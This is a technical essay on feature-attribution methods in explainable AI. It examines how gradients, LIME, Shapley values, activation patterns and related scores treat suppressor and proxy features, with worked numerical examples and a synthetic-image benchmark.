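The amount a patient eats at breakfast is independent of whether they have diabetes. But a reading of 129 is the expected value for both a healthy patient who ate 110 grams of carbohydrates and a diabetic patient who ate 10 grams. So once we know the reading, a bigger breakfast means diabetes is less likely, and the Shapley values for breakfast show a negative effect. A reader who took them at face value would conclude that one large breakfast protects against diabetes.

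People would reject that conclusion only because they already know how breakfast affects blood sugar. Martin and Haufe stress that a factor that really does lower the risk could get the same negative score, and that the data alone cannot always separate the two cases. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated until someone takes the glucose reading into account, and then each becomes evidence against the other. Wilming and colleagues give the running example the same structure, with feature 1 as the collider.

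Of the four definitions, only standalone importance satisfies the statistical association property. In the running example, feature 2 has a conditional importance of 0.221 and a Shapley share of 0.110, and the optimal model uses it. A method that calculated any of these three without error would therefore violate the property, so better estimates cannot settle the dispute.

The argument is weakest in its claim about readers. Wilming and colleagues present the property as a minimal assumption that they believe people typically make when they see an explanation, but they did not test this belief on readers. It is plausible, and it fits a passage they quote from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a doctor uses the highlighted symptoms to decide whether to trust a flu diagnosis, but a software engineer may well make a different assumption.

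The requirement also excludes some relevant features. Wilming and colleagues concede that a feature can affect the target in two ways that cancel out, leaving no association, but they consider such cases artificial. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but a drug that doctors give mainly to their sickest patients could come close to it, because the patients who take it might survive no more often than the others even if it helps. Martin and Haufe call single-feature association insufficient because some features matter only in combination.

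### The case for crediting whatever the model uses

If an explanation is meant to describe a model, feature 2 should get credit, because changing it while holding feature 1 fixed changes the output. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) calls this kind of importance "attributive": a positive score means only that the feature is useful to that particular model. Chen and colleagues call such a score "true to the model", as opposed to "true to the data", and consider it the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

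Chen and colleagues, like Wachter and colleagues, use the example of an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to reverse the decision. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features with the same two versions of the Shapley value as in the gene experiment. They then set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their average values, one by one, and recorded the predicted risk of default. This time, the predicted risk fell much further with the version that credits only features in the model's formula. Because the experiment measured only the model's output, it shows which changes would help an applicant get a loan from this model, but not whether they would make the applicant more likely to repay it.

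Importance can also be defined without reference to association. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adopts the minimal requirement that importance should reflect how much predictive power a feature provides to the model. Feature 2 provides a lot of predictive power, since the error rate rises from 3.1% to 13.2% without it.

Someone responsible for a deployed model has good reason to care whether it uses feature 2. Suppose feature 2 comes from a sensor that breaks and always reads zero. The classifier then has only feature 1 to work with, and its error rate becomes 13.2%. Or suppose that after a change in the equipment, the shared noise enters feature 1 with the opposite sign. Subtracting feature 2 now doubles the shared noise instead of cancelling it, and the error rate reaches 25.6%, almost twice that of a classifier that had never used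 feature 2. A score of zero for feature 2 would describe the data correctly but give no warning of either failure.

Pruning a model means removing inputs it doesn't need. An engineer who chose which inputs to remove by their standalone importance would remove the suppressor and keep the proxy. Both decisions would be wrong, because removing the suppressor quadruples the errors and removing the proxy changes nothing. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune a model legitimately needs to know which features it uses.

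### What each side replies

Wilming and colleagues also accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging. But they argue that studying the model without its data is not enough, because correlated features don't change independently. In the running example, raising feature 2 by 1 while holding feature 1 fixed lowers the uncorrected score, feature 1 − 1.012 × feature 2, by 1.012. But in the data, when feature 2 is higher by 1, feature 1 is higher by 1.012 on average. The two changes cancel, so the average score stays the same. The score is sensitive to feature 2, but this sensitivity describes combinations of values that are less typical of the data.

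This reply doesn't fully answer the engineer. A broken sensor produces unusual combinations of values that the training data lack, and that is when the sensor's effect on the output matters. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) notes that model auditors are interested even in how models behave on unrealistic inputs.

A better reply is that an engineer can't tell from attribution alone how the model uses a feature. This matters because many engineers look at attributions to find shortcut learning, where a model relies on something that happens to go with the class in the training data, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark could instead be a suppressor, which the model uses to remove unwanted variation. The watermark could get a high score in both cases.

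The suppressor dataset and the separate-evidence dataset have the same best classifier, with weights 0.703 and −0.711. If the source of the shared noise in the suppressor dataset disappears, feature 2 is always zero, feature 1 no longer contains noise that needs cancelling, and accuracy stays at 96.9%. If the link between feature 2 and the class disappears in the separate-evidence dataset, as if new pictures no longer carried the telltale watermark, accuracy falls from 92.4% to 80.9%. An engineer who sees only the model and its weights cannot tell which of these will happen.

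So an engineer can learn from a score for use that a feature deserves attention, but not what to do about it. A score that satisfies the association property has a similar limit, because it would correctly flag the watermark in the second dataset but would also flag any genuine sign of the class. Haufe and colleagues agree that deciding whether a feature is a confounder, a real cause or effect of the target, or a suppressor requires knowing how the data were generated.

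Martin and Haufe try to build causal knowledge into the score. Their cc-Shapley values measure a feature's importance while treating the other features as if someone had set them by hand rather than observed them. If the doctor sets the glucose level by hand, breakfast no longer affects it, so the level can't link breakfast with diabetes. Breakfast then gets a score of zero, while glucose still gets credit for the information it adds once breakfast is known. The user has to supply a causal diagram, which is rarely available for 1,000 genes.

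Wilming and colleagues suggest a simpler compromise of reporting only features that are associated with the target and that a model-based method also highlights. Feature 2 would then count only in the separate-evidence dataset. It is excluded as a suppressor because it is not associated with the target, and as a proxy because the model does not use it. MinShap, a recent measure which Raskutti and colleagues describe, gives the same result here. It replaces the Shapley average with the smallest contribution that a feature makes to any set of the others, which for feature 2 is 0 as a suppressor, 0 as a proxy and 0.117 as separate evidence. MinShap is meant to find features with conditional importance, not to reject suppressors. It assumes that a feature that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to a larger one, and suppressors violate that assumption. When the goal is pruning, both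 compromises wrongly exclude the suppressor.

Which side is right depends on what the score is for, and much of the disagreement is about what a score should mean by default. For a heat map shown to a doctor or a patient, association seems the safer default, because few of them will have heard of suppressors. For a developer's own tests, that default would hide dependencies that can break the model. Raskutti and colleagues reject the idea of a universally correct definition and conclude that researchers should compare two methods in a benchmark only if both are meant to measure the same kind of relevance.

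### Which decisions each definition serves

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen match each definition of importance to the decisions it suits. Standalone importance is useful for screening a long list of variables, or for finding a cheap substitute when some measurements are unavailable. In the mirror case, a clinic that couldn't afford to measure feature 1 could measure feature 2 and still get 80% of its explanatory value. Conditional importance should guide the decision whether to collect another measurement. A clinic that already measures feature 1 would gain a lot from adding the suppressor and nothing from adding the proxy. Shapley shares suit cases where several correlated measurements reflect the same underlying thing and the credit has to be divided among them. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen add that giving a proxy some of the credit is not an error in these cases.

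| Decision | Suitable definition | If feature 2 is the suppressor | If feature 2 is the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the feature as a lead on the disease | Standalone | No | Yes |
| Use the feature as a cheap substitute | Standalone | No | Yes |
| Measure it in addition to feature 1 | Conditional | Yes | No |
| Remove it from the model | Use by the optimal model | No | Yes |
| Divide credit among overlapping features | Shapley share | 0.110 | 0.222 |
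| Change the feature to change the class | Causal effect | No | No |

Many projects involve more than one of these decisions. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. Auditing means sceptically checking the model against known facts or standards. Learning from the model requires trusting it, which scientists should do only after several rounds of auditing. The same geneticist might therefore look at conditional importance first and standalone importance later. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) argues that analysts often mainly want to learn about the process behind the data, and that it is often unclear what heuristic scores reveal about that process.

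The last row of the table needs a definition that isn't among the four. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature causally irrelevant if setting it to different values by hand never changes the distribution of the target. In the running example, the class determines the features and not the other way round, so even feature 1 is causally irrelevant. Haufe and colleagues compare this to a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour may change a model's prediction, but the patient still has the condition. The association property would not prevent someone from mistaking feature 1 for a cause of the class, since feature 1 satisfies that property.

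A feature can also have a causal effect but no conditional importance. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and a model already has the patient's current blood pressure, then knowing whether the patient takes the drug doesn't improve the prediction. The drug's conditional importance is therefore zero, but its standalone importance would be positive in a randomised trial. Raskutti and colleagues prove that under randomisation a feature has no association with the target exactly when it has no causal effect on it. Outside a trial, neither conditional nor standalone importance is a safe basis for choosing a treatment.

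The choice of definition also matters for fairness. Raskutti and colleagues show that several common fairness criteria each amount to requiring that a protected attribute, such as age or sex, be irrelevant in a different sense. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute. Equalised odds requires this among people with the same true outcome. Individual fairness, as they read it, requires the prediction to stay the same if only the attribute changes.

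Suppose feature 2 in the running example is a protected attribute. The best classifier violates individual fairness because it gives feature 2 a large weight. But its output is *y* plus noise that is independent of feature 2, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds. The error rate is 3.1% for every value of feature 2.

An auditor who saw only the large weight might demand that the developers remove the attribute. The classifier would then rely on feature 1, which still contains the shared noise. Among people in class −1, it would misclassify 30% of those whose feature 2 is one standard deviation above average, but less than 0.1% of those one standard deviation below average. Removing the attribute would satisfy individual fairness but violate the other two criteria.

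## Which methods credit the uninformative feature when calculated exactly?

Wilming and colleagues worked out what about a dozen attribution methods give for the Bayes-optimal classifier of the two-feature model. What they wanted to know was whether feature 2, which is independent of the class, gets a score of zero. (Whether a non-zero score is an error depends on the definition of relevance.)

In the running example, the classifier's output is

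*f* = 0.703*x*₁ − 0.711*x*₂

and it chooses class +1 when *f* is positive. Local methods also need an input to explain. The earlier draw from class +1 will do, with −0.23 for feature 1 and −1.06 for feature 2. Its output is −0.16 + 0.75 = 0.59, so the classifier gets it right.

Direct recalculation shows errors in three of the formulas printed in the paper, so the numbers below are the recalculated ones. The errors change the size of some scores but never whether feature 2 gets a score of zero.

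### Gradients and LIME

The gradient here is just the weights, (0.703, −0.711), for every input. Feature 2 therefore gets a non-zero score whenever the noise is correlated.

The same goes for DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, two methods for visualizing what an image network has detected. They differ from the gradient only in how they treat rectifiers, units that replace negative values with zero. A linear model has no rectifiers, so both methods return its weights, as Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning how to explain neural networks*.

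In the heartbeat example, the same noise entered both channels equally, and the weights were 1 and −1. Kindermans and colleagues use the same set-up to show that the noise alone sets the direction of the weights in this example. If the noise enters feature 2 twice as strongly, the weights become 1 and −1/2, although the class still affects the data in the same way. If the noise enters both features equally but the class also shifts feature 2, by half as much as feature 1, the weights grow but keep the proportion 1 to −1. When the noise is instead uncorrelated and equally strong in every feature, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the best weights point along the signal pattern.

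LIME, which fits a linear model to altered copies of an input, gives a similar result. Wilming and colleagues rely on a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that, for a linear classifier and independently drawn Gaussian copies, LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to the gradient. Feature 2 therefore again gets a slightly larger score than feature 1, with the opposite sign. Drawing the copies from the real, correlated distribution would not help, because the classifier is a linear function of both features and a linear fit to both recovers its weights wherever the copies lie.

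### Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and partial dependence

For integrated gradients, the average gradient along the path is just the weight, because the gradient is the same everywhere:

score of feature *j* = *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − baselineⱼ)

With a baseline of zero, which is also the average input, feature 1 gets an attribution of −0.16 and feature 2 gets 0.75. Feature 1 therefore counts against the correct answer, even though it is the only feature that carries information about the class. Feature 2 is uninformative but gets more than the entire output.

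The formula in the paper is *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ² − baselineⱼ²)/2, which would be right if the gradient were *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. It gives scores of 0.02 and −0.40. These cannot be integrated gradients, because they don't add up to the change in the output, 0.59. Under either formula, feature 2 normally gets a non-zero score.

For a linear model, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, the same as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Kindermans and colleagues explain the odd scores by splitting the input into its sources. In the example, feature 1's score of −0.16 consists of 0.70 from the class, −0.75 from the shared noise and −0.11 from its own noise. Feature 2's score of 0.75 is entirely shared noise. The shared noise cancels when the classifier adds the two contributions, but relevance propagation shows them separately. Kindermans and colleagues blame this for the noisy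 look of its heat maps.

A variant called the *w*²-rule divides the output in proportion to the squared weights. This gives 0.29 to feature 1 and 0.30 to feature 2.

Deep Taylor decomposition, a generalisation of relevance propagation, compares the input with a root point, another input for which the output is zero. Feature *j* gets the score *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − rootⱼ). Any point on the decision boundary can be the root point, and the scores depend heavily on which one is chosen. Choosing (−1.07, −1.06) gives all of the 0.59 to feature 1, while choosing (−0.23, −0.23) gives all of it to feature 2. Wilming and colleagues cite work showing that the method can produce almost any explanation in more complex settings too.

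A partial dependence plot shows the average output for each value of one feature. To calculate it for feature 2, one sets feature 2 to a fixed value in every example, leaves feature 1 unchanged, and averages the outputs. Feature 1 averages zero, so the average output is *w*₂*x*₂. The plot is a straight line that falls by 0.711 for each unit increase in feature 2, and a reader could easily conclude that high values of feature 2 indicate class −1.

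The averaging also pairs values that rarely occur together, such as a very high feature 2 with a very low feature 1. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, object to partial dependence plots for this reason, since a flexible model such as a regression tree can't be trusted to extrapolate to such combinations. This extrapolation isn't a problem for a linear classifier, and the line correctly describes the classifier's formula, but it doesn't show how feature 2 relates to the class.

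### Counterfactuals

For a linear classifier, the smallest change that flips the decision runs along the weights:

nearest boundary point = *x* − *f* · *w*

In the example, feature 1 falls by 0.41 and feature 2 rises by 0.42, which leads to the point (−0.65, −0.64). Feature 2 has to change for any input that isn't already on the boundary.

Wilming and colleagues give a formula for the shift where they mean the endpoint, and one sign in the formula is wrong. Taken literally, the formula puts the counterfactual at (0.41, −0.65). The output there is 0.76, which is further from the boundary than the output at the original input.

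The result for counterfactuals depends on using Euclidean distance. Under the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the noise, the shortest path runs along Σ*w* instead of *w*. Since Σ*w* is a multiple of *a* = (1, 0), only feature 1 changes. The counterfactual is then (−1.07, −1.06), the same as the first root point above.

### Shuffling a feature or setting its weight to zero

Wilming and colleagues measure the classifier's performance by the average squared difference between the label and the output. With the label equal to +1 or −1, this error is

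1 − 2*w*₁ + *w*₁²(*s*₁² + 1) + *w*₂²*s*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*c**s*₁*s*₂

The 1 is the variance of the label, and −2*w*₁ reflects the agreement between label and output. The next two terms are the two features' contributions to the variance of the output, and the last term comes from the covariance between the features. In the running example, the error is 1 − 1.406 + 0.889 + 0.253 − 0.506 = 0.23.

Permutation importance leaves the variances as they are. Shuffling feature 2 removes only the covariance term, and the error rises by 0.51. Shuffling feature 1 also removes the agreement with the label, and the error rises by 1.91. Substituting *w*₂ = −*w*₁*c**s*₁/*s*₂ gives

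permutation importance of feature 1 = 2*w*₁ + 2*w*₁²*c*²*s*₁²

permutation importance of feature 2 = 2*w*₁²*c*²*s*₁²

The alternative is to remove a feature by setting its weight to zero. Both terms that contain *w*₂ then disappear. One of them was raising the error and the other lowering it by twice as much, so the net increase is *w*₁²*c*²*s*₁², or 0.25. Doing the same to feature 1 costs 1.02:

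increase for feature 1 = 2*w*₁ − *w*₁² + *w*₁²*s*₁²(2*c*² − 1)

Removing feature 2 lowers accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%, and shuffling it lowers accuracy further, to 80.9%. Without feature 2, the classifier can't subtract the shared noise from feature 1. When feature 2 is shuffled, that noise remains and the classifier also subtracts the shared noise of an unrelated example, which doubles the variance of the noise in its score.

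The exact sizes depend on the scale of the weights. With the regression weights of 0.776 and −0.786 instead of unit-length weights, the two permutation importances would be 2.17 and 0.62. The score of feature 2 is nonzero at any scale as long as the noise is correlated.

### Why this undermines tests of faithfulness

Setting a weight to zero is also the simplest form of the deletion test. If a method has given feature 2 a high score, removing the feature makes the classifier worse, so the method passes as faithful. *Explainable AI needs formalization* concludes that such tests share the limitations of the methods they are meant to judge. The tests it lists include pixel flipping (the deletion test applied to images), permutation importance, and two later variants, one that retrains the network and one that tries to remove the traces of deletion.

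With only two features, the deletion test ranks them in the expected order because removing feature 1 reduces the classifier to chance accuracy, but this order is not guaranteed with more features. For example, suppose that three features each consist of *y*, shared noise with a variance of 1 and their own noise with a variance of 0.25, and that feature 4 is the shared noise alone. The best weights are in the proportion 1, 1, 1 and −3. Removing feature 4 reduces the accuracy from almost 100% to 83.2%, while removing one of the informative features only reduces it to 94.9%. A researcher who compared two methods by deleting each one's top feature would therefore choose the method that ranks the uninformative feature first.

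The result also depends on how many features the researcher deletes. After two deletions, accuracy is 82.7% if the first method also deletes an informative feature and 68.6% if the second method deletes two informative features, so the second method now looks better. This happens because feature 4's weight is too large when only one informative feature is left, so feature 4 adds more noise than it cancels.

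Retraining the classifier after each deletion, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposed for images, removes that side effect but makes the underlying problem worse. A retrained classifier still reaches 99.8% accuracy without one informative feature and 97.7% without two, because it can use the remaining informative features instead. No other feature can replace the suppressor, so accuracy without it stays at 83.2%.

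The deletion test is still useful for finding out which inputs a model needs, and it correctly shows that this model needs feature 4. But it can't be used as an independent check on whether a method has found the features associated with the target.

### The activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues developed the activation pattern in their 2014 neuroimaging paper, starting from a distinction between two kinds of model. A backward model goes from the data to the quantity of interest, as a classifier does:

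*f* = *w*ᵀ*x*

A forward model goes the other way and describes how the quantity of interest shows up in each feature:

*x* = *p* · *f* + remainder

Here *p* has one number per feature, and the remainder is the part of the features that is uncorrelated with *f*. A neuroscientist wants the numbers in *p* because they show where a signal appears and how strongly, while the weights show only how to extract it.

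Finding *p* takes two steps. Multiplying both sides of the forward model by *f* and averaging over the data gives Cov(*x*, *f*) = *p* · Var(*f*), because the remainder is uncorrelated with *f*. And since *f* is *w*ᵀ*x*, the covariance of the features with *f* is the data covariance times the weights. So

*p* = Σₓ*w* / Var(*f*)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features over the whole dataset, including the differences between the classes. Haufe and colleagues prove that this forward model is the only one that fits a given backward model. They also extend it to models with several outputs. With a single output, the division by Var(*f*) rescales every entry equally, so it is common to leave it out.

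For the Bayes-optimal classifier, the pattern recovers *a*. The data covariance is the noise covariance plus the part due to the class, Σₓ = Σ + *aa*ᵀ, and *w* is proportional to Σ⁻¹*a*. Then

Σₓ*w* = Σ*w* + *a*(*a*ᵀ*w*)

The first term is a multiple of ΣΣ⁻¹*a*, which equals *a*, and the second is also a multiple of *a*. Their sum is therefore a multiple of *a*, so any feature that the class does not shift gets exactly zero.

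In the running example, the total variance of feature 1 is 1.8 and its covariance with feature 2 is 0.506, so

feature 1: 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.905

feature 2: 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0

The entry for feature 1 is *w*₁(1 + *s*₁²(1 − *c*²)). Wilming and colleagues give *w*₁*s*₁²(1 − *c*²), or 0.202, which is the value from the noise covariance alone. Feature 2 gets zero in both calculations because both terms in the sum above are multiples of *a*.

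The pattern also distinguishes the two datasets that share the weights 0.703 and −0.711. Its entries are in the ratio 1 to 0 when feature 2 is a suppressor and 1 to −0.632, again the signal pattern, when feature 2 is separate evidence. For the proxy, the weights are 1 and 0, but the pattern's entries are in the ratio 1 to 0.632. The pattern therefore gives substantial credit to a feature that the classifier ignores, as expected of a score that follows association with the target.

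Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that for a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the label. Calculating that covariance doesn't require a classifier. In this case the pattern describes the data correctly, but it reveals nothing that a comparison of the class averages would not.

Their simulation supports this. They generated 100 datasets with 64 recording channels, in which a strong distractor overlapped with the signal, and fitted logistic regressions with and without penalties on large weights. The weights correlated with the true signal pattern at only 0.44 without a penalty, and at 0.65 and 0.76 with the two penalties they tried. The activation patterns from the same classifiers and the covariance of each channel with the label all correlated with it at between 0.96 and 0.99. Penalties that force most weights to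 zero did not remove the false signal in the corner where only the distractor was present.

The pattern is more useful when the label isn't available, as when a method searches brain recordings for hidden signals. It can also describe a particular decoder. Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, used linear classifiers to turn one participant's brain activity into speech sounds, which were not yet intelligible. They converted the weights into patterns to see which brain areas contributed, and found that the main ones were the inferior and middle frontal cortex. But they had first selected 150 features by their correlation with the loudness of the speech, so a pure suppressor was unlikely to get into the classifiers.

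### M-plots and FIRM

A partial dependence plot varies one feature while the other keeps its usual distribution. An M-plot, or marginal plot, averages the output over only the examples that have a given value of the feature. The name "M-plot" comes from *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*.

The difference decides the verdict on feature 2. Among examples with a given value of feature 2, feature 1 averages 1.012*x*₂ because of the shared noise. The average output is therefore

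0.703 × 1.012*x*₂ − 0.711*x*₂ = 0

The M-plot for feature 2 is a flat line at zero, where the partial dependence plot had a slope of −0.711.

For feature 1, one needs the average of feature 2 at a given *x*₁. Feature 2 is related only to the noise in feature 1, and the expected noise is *x*₁ minus the expected class. For two bell curves centred on +1 and −1, the expected class is tanh(*x*₁/*s*₁²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. This leads to

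M-plot of feature 1 = *w*₁[*x*₁ − *c*²(*x*₁ − tanh(*x*₁/*s*₁²))]

At *x*₁ = 1, the M-plot has a height of 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the partial dependence plot.

For the proxy, the partial dependence plot is more accurate than the M-plot. It is correctly flat because the classifier doesn't use feature 2, while the M-plot slopes upwards. Wilming and colleagues also mention a finding that M-plots can mislead when the target depends on an interaction between features, though their own model has no such interaction. Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects plots to avoid the problems of both kinds of plot. These add up the model's local slopes, averaged over real examples. But in the linear model for the suppressor, the slope for feature 2 is −0.711 everywhere, so the accumulated local effects plot credits the suppressor just as a partial dependence plot does.

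The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) condenses an M-plot into one number. Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) define it in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* as the standard deviation of the average output as the feature varies over the data. Feature 2 has a flat M-plot, so its FIRM is zero.

If the features are Gaussian, FIRM for a linear model is the activation pattern Σₓ*w* with each entry divided by its feature's standard deviation. For feature 1, that is 0.905 / 1.342 = 0.675. The exact value in the running example is 0.685. It differs slightly because the noise is Gaussian but feature 1 combines two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. Wilming and colleagues prove only that the score is positive, with a lower bound of 0.298 in this example.

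Because of the division, recording a feature in other units doesn't change its score. Zien and colleagues also wanted a measure that could find features the model doesn't use directly. They hid the sequence GATTACA in 2,500 strings of DNA and replaced one of its letters at random, which left it intact only about a quarter of the time. A classifier trained to tell these strings from 2,500 others relied on shorter fragments, which were more likely to survive. Its weights for the full sequence were erratic, but FIRM identified the sequence clearly because it correlates with the fragments. FIRM credits correlated features and ignores the suppressor because its score depends on how the output behaves in the data, not on the model's formula.

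### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Each neuron in a deep network first calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, which allowed Kindermans and colleagues to extend the activation pattern from linear models to deep networks. They use the training data to estimate a pattern for each neuron, which describes how its inputs vary with its weighted sum. A gradient calculation works back from the output to the pixels, multiplying by the weights at each layer. PatternNet does the same but multiplies by the patterns, which gives an estimate of the signal the network has detected. PatternAttribution multiplies by the product of each weight and its pattern entry, which gives each pixel's contribution to the output.

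In the running example with a single linear neuron, the pattern, this time divided by Var(*f*), is (1.423, 0). PatternNet multiplies it by the output, 0.59, to get a signal of (0.84, 0). Subtracting this signal from the input leaves (−1.07, −1.06), which is exactly the shared noise in the two features. PatternAttribution multiplies the pattern by the weights, which gives (1, 0), so it attributes all of the 0.59 to feature 1 and none to feature 2. This amounts to deep Taylor decomposition with the shared noise as the root point. Deep Taylor decomposition leaves the choice of root point open, and PatternAttribution learns it from data.

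Kindermans and colleagues adjust for rectifiers by estimating one pattern for positive weighted sums and another for negative ones. A rectifier blocks negative values, so a neuron's weights only have to cancel noise when its weighted sum is positive, and that noise may differ from the noise when the sum is negative.

They tested this on VGG-16, an image network. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could still predict the neuron's weighted sum. The better the estimate captures the signal, the worse this prediction should be. In the first layer, the weights estimated the signal direction fairly well. In the higher layers, they were not much better than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better throughout. This suggests that the weights in a real network also serve largely to cancel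 noise. It is weaker evidence that the patterns are correct, since Kindermans and colleagues derived them to do well on this measure.

The second test was a deletion test, which replaced 9-by-9-pixel patches of each image with their average colour in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the network lost confidence. The two-sided patterns did best by a wide margin. The single linear pattern did worse than the weights and beat only a random order. If deletion tests reward methods for crediting noise cancellation, the linear pattern's poor result may not count against it, but the two-sided patterns' good result isn't strong support for them either.

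The guarantee that a suppressor gets zero covers one linear neuron. In a network, PatternNet and PatternAttribution combine thousands of separate estimates, and nothing in the derivation ensures that the combination has the same property. (Later work adapts the pattern to non-linear models in other ways.)

### What the methods that give zero have in common

The activation pattern, M-plots, FIRM and the two network methods all use the covariance of the data. Haufe and colleagues see the opposite approach, treating the features as independent, as the main technical limitation of existing attribution methods. The gradient and the ordinary counterfactual change feature 2 without accounting for how feature 1 normally changes with it. Partial dependence and permutation importance combine feature 2 from one example with feature 1 from another. If the noise were uncorrelated, the weight of feature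 2 would be zero and all of the methods would agree.

But a method can use the covariance and still credit feature 2. LIME would return the weights even with realistic samples. Accumulated local effects plots average over real examples but also credit feature 2, as do conditional Shapley values. The activation pattern, M-plots and FIRM avoid this because they relate the output to one feature at a time, while the other features vary as they do in the data. The best classifier's output is independent of feature 2, so any such score for feature 2 must be zero.

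The activation pattern no longer gives feature 2 a zero if the classifier uses only feature 1. Such a classifier has the weights (1, 0), but its output still contains the shared noise and therefore covaries with feature 2. The activation pattern is (1.8, 0.506), so feature 2 gets more than a quarter of feature 1's score, although it is independent of the class and the classifier doesn't use it. An M-plot for feature 2 would slope upwards, and its FIRM score would be positive. Haufe and colleagues warn about this and recommend checking a decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. The methods that failed for the best classifier correctly give feature 2 a score of zero here, because a feature with a weight of zero has a gradient and a permutation importance of zero.

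The table gives the scores for the best classifier in the running example. Local scores refer to the input (−0.23, −1.06).

| Method | What the score is | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weight | 0.703 | −0.711 |
| LIME | Proportional to the weight | 0.703 × constant | −0.711 × constant |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | Weight × value | −0.16 | 0.75 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | Weight × value | −0.16 | 0.75 |
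| Partial dependence | Slope of the plot | 0.703 | −0.711 |
| Counterfactual, ordinary distance | Change needed | −0.41 | 0.42 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Setting the weight to zero | Rise in squared error | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Activation pattern | Covariance with the output | 0.905 | 0 |
| M-plot | Height of the plot at a feature value of 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| FIRM | Standard deviation of the M-plot | 0.685 | 0 |
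| PatternAttribution | Share of the output | 0.59 | 0 |

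## What happened when the methods were run on generated images?

The exact results cover two features and a classifier whose weights come from a formula. Wilming and colleagues had earlier studied the same question experimentally, with 64 features and classifiers trained on a limited number of examples. They generated small images in which only some pixels carry information about the class, and checked which pixels each attribution method highlighted. They left a theoretical explanation of each method's behavior to future work, and later took this up in the exact calculations.

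### How the images are built

Each image has 8 by 8 pixels and is a weighted sum of three components:

image = λ₁ × signal + λ₂ × distractor + λ₃ × noise

The signal is the signal pattern *a* multiplied by the class label, +1 or −1, as in the two-feature model. The distractor is a second fixed pattern. For each image, the computer multiplies it by a new random number from a standard bell curve, regardless of the class. The noise is Gaussian and affects every pixel. Signal and distractor each consist of two blobs, and they overlap in one corner:

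| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Signal and distractor | Distractor only |
| Lower | Signal only | Neither |

The upper-left pixels correspond to feature 1 in the running example, and the upper-right pixels to feature 2. A classifier can use the upper-right pixels to subtract the distractor from the upper-left pixels. The lower-left pixels have no counterpart in the running example, because they contain the signal without the distractor.

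To get a random noise covariance, Wilming and colleagues draw 64 variances between 0 and 1 and add a hundredth of the largest to each, so the largest is then at most 101 times the smallest. They assign these variances to 64 randomly chosen perpendicular directions in the space of possible images. A typical direction involves all the pixels, so the noise in almost any two pixels is correlated. A classifier can therefore use any uninformative pixel to cancel noise, even one in the lower right. The distractor differs from the rest of the noise only in having a known shape. Wilming and colleagues included it mainly to make the heat maps easy to judge by eye, since any importance in the right half of the image is a false positive under their definition.

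Before adding the components, they divide each one by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared values across the whole dataset. All three then have the same size, so only the factors λ determine their proportions. The factors add up to 1, and the distractor and the noise always get equal shares. The signal factor is 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08.

These values are small. At the highest one, the distractor and the noise each have a factor of 0.46. Variance grows with the square of the factor, so the signal makes up

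0.08² / (0.08² + 0.46² + 0.46²) = 1.5%

of the total variance. At 0.02, it makes up less than 0.1%. The classifiers still reach nearly perfect accuracy at 0.08, because the signal is concentrated in one direction and the noise is spread over 64. Along an average direction, the noise has a variance of 0.46² / 64 = 0.0033, about half the signal's 0.0064. The distractor is much stronger, but it also lies in a single direction, so the classifier can largely subtract it.

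Each signal strength has 100 datasets of 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for testing. The distractor and the noise are both Gaussian and have the same distribution in both classes, so the best possible classifier is again linear. Wilming and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression and a single-layer linear neural network on each dataset, both without a penalty on large weights. They included the network because some attribution methods only work on networks. In theory both classifiers should learn the same weights, but in practice the weights differed slightly. With no signal, accuracy was 50% on the test images and 60% on the training images, so the classifiers had memorised a little of the noise.

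### How the maps are scored

The ground truth is the set of pixels where the signal pattern is not zero. Wilming and colleagues take the absolute value of every score, because a large negative score also marks a pixel as important. They then use two measures to compare these values with the ground truth.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

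The other measure, PREC90, is the precision at a specificity of 90%. It uses the lowest threshold for calling a pixel important that keeps at least 90% of the uninformative pixels below it. The precision is the share of pixels above this threshold that are informative.

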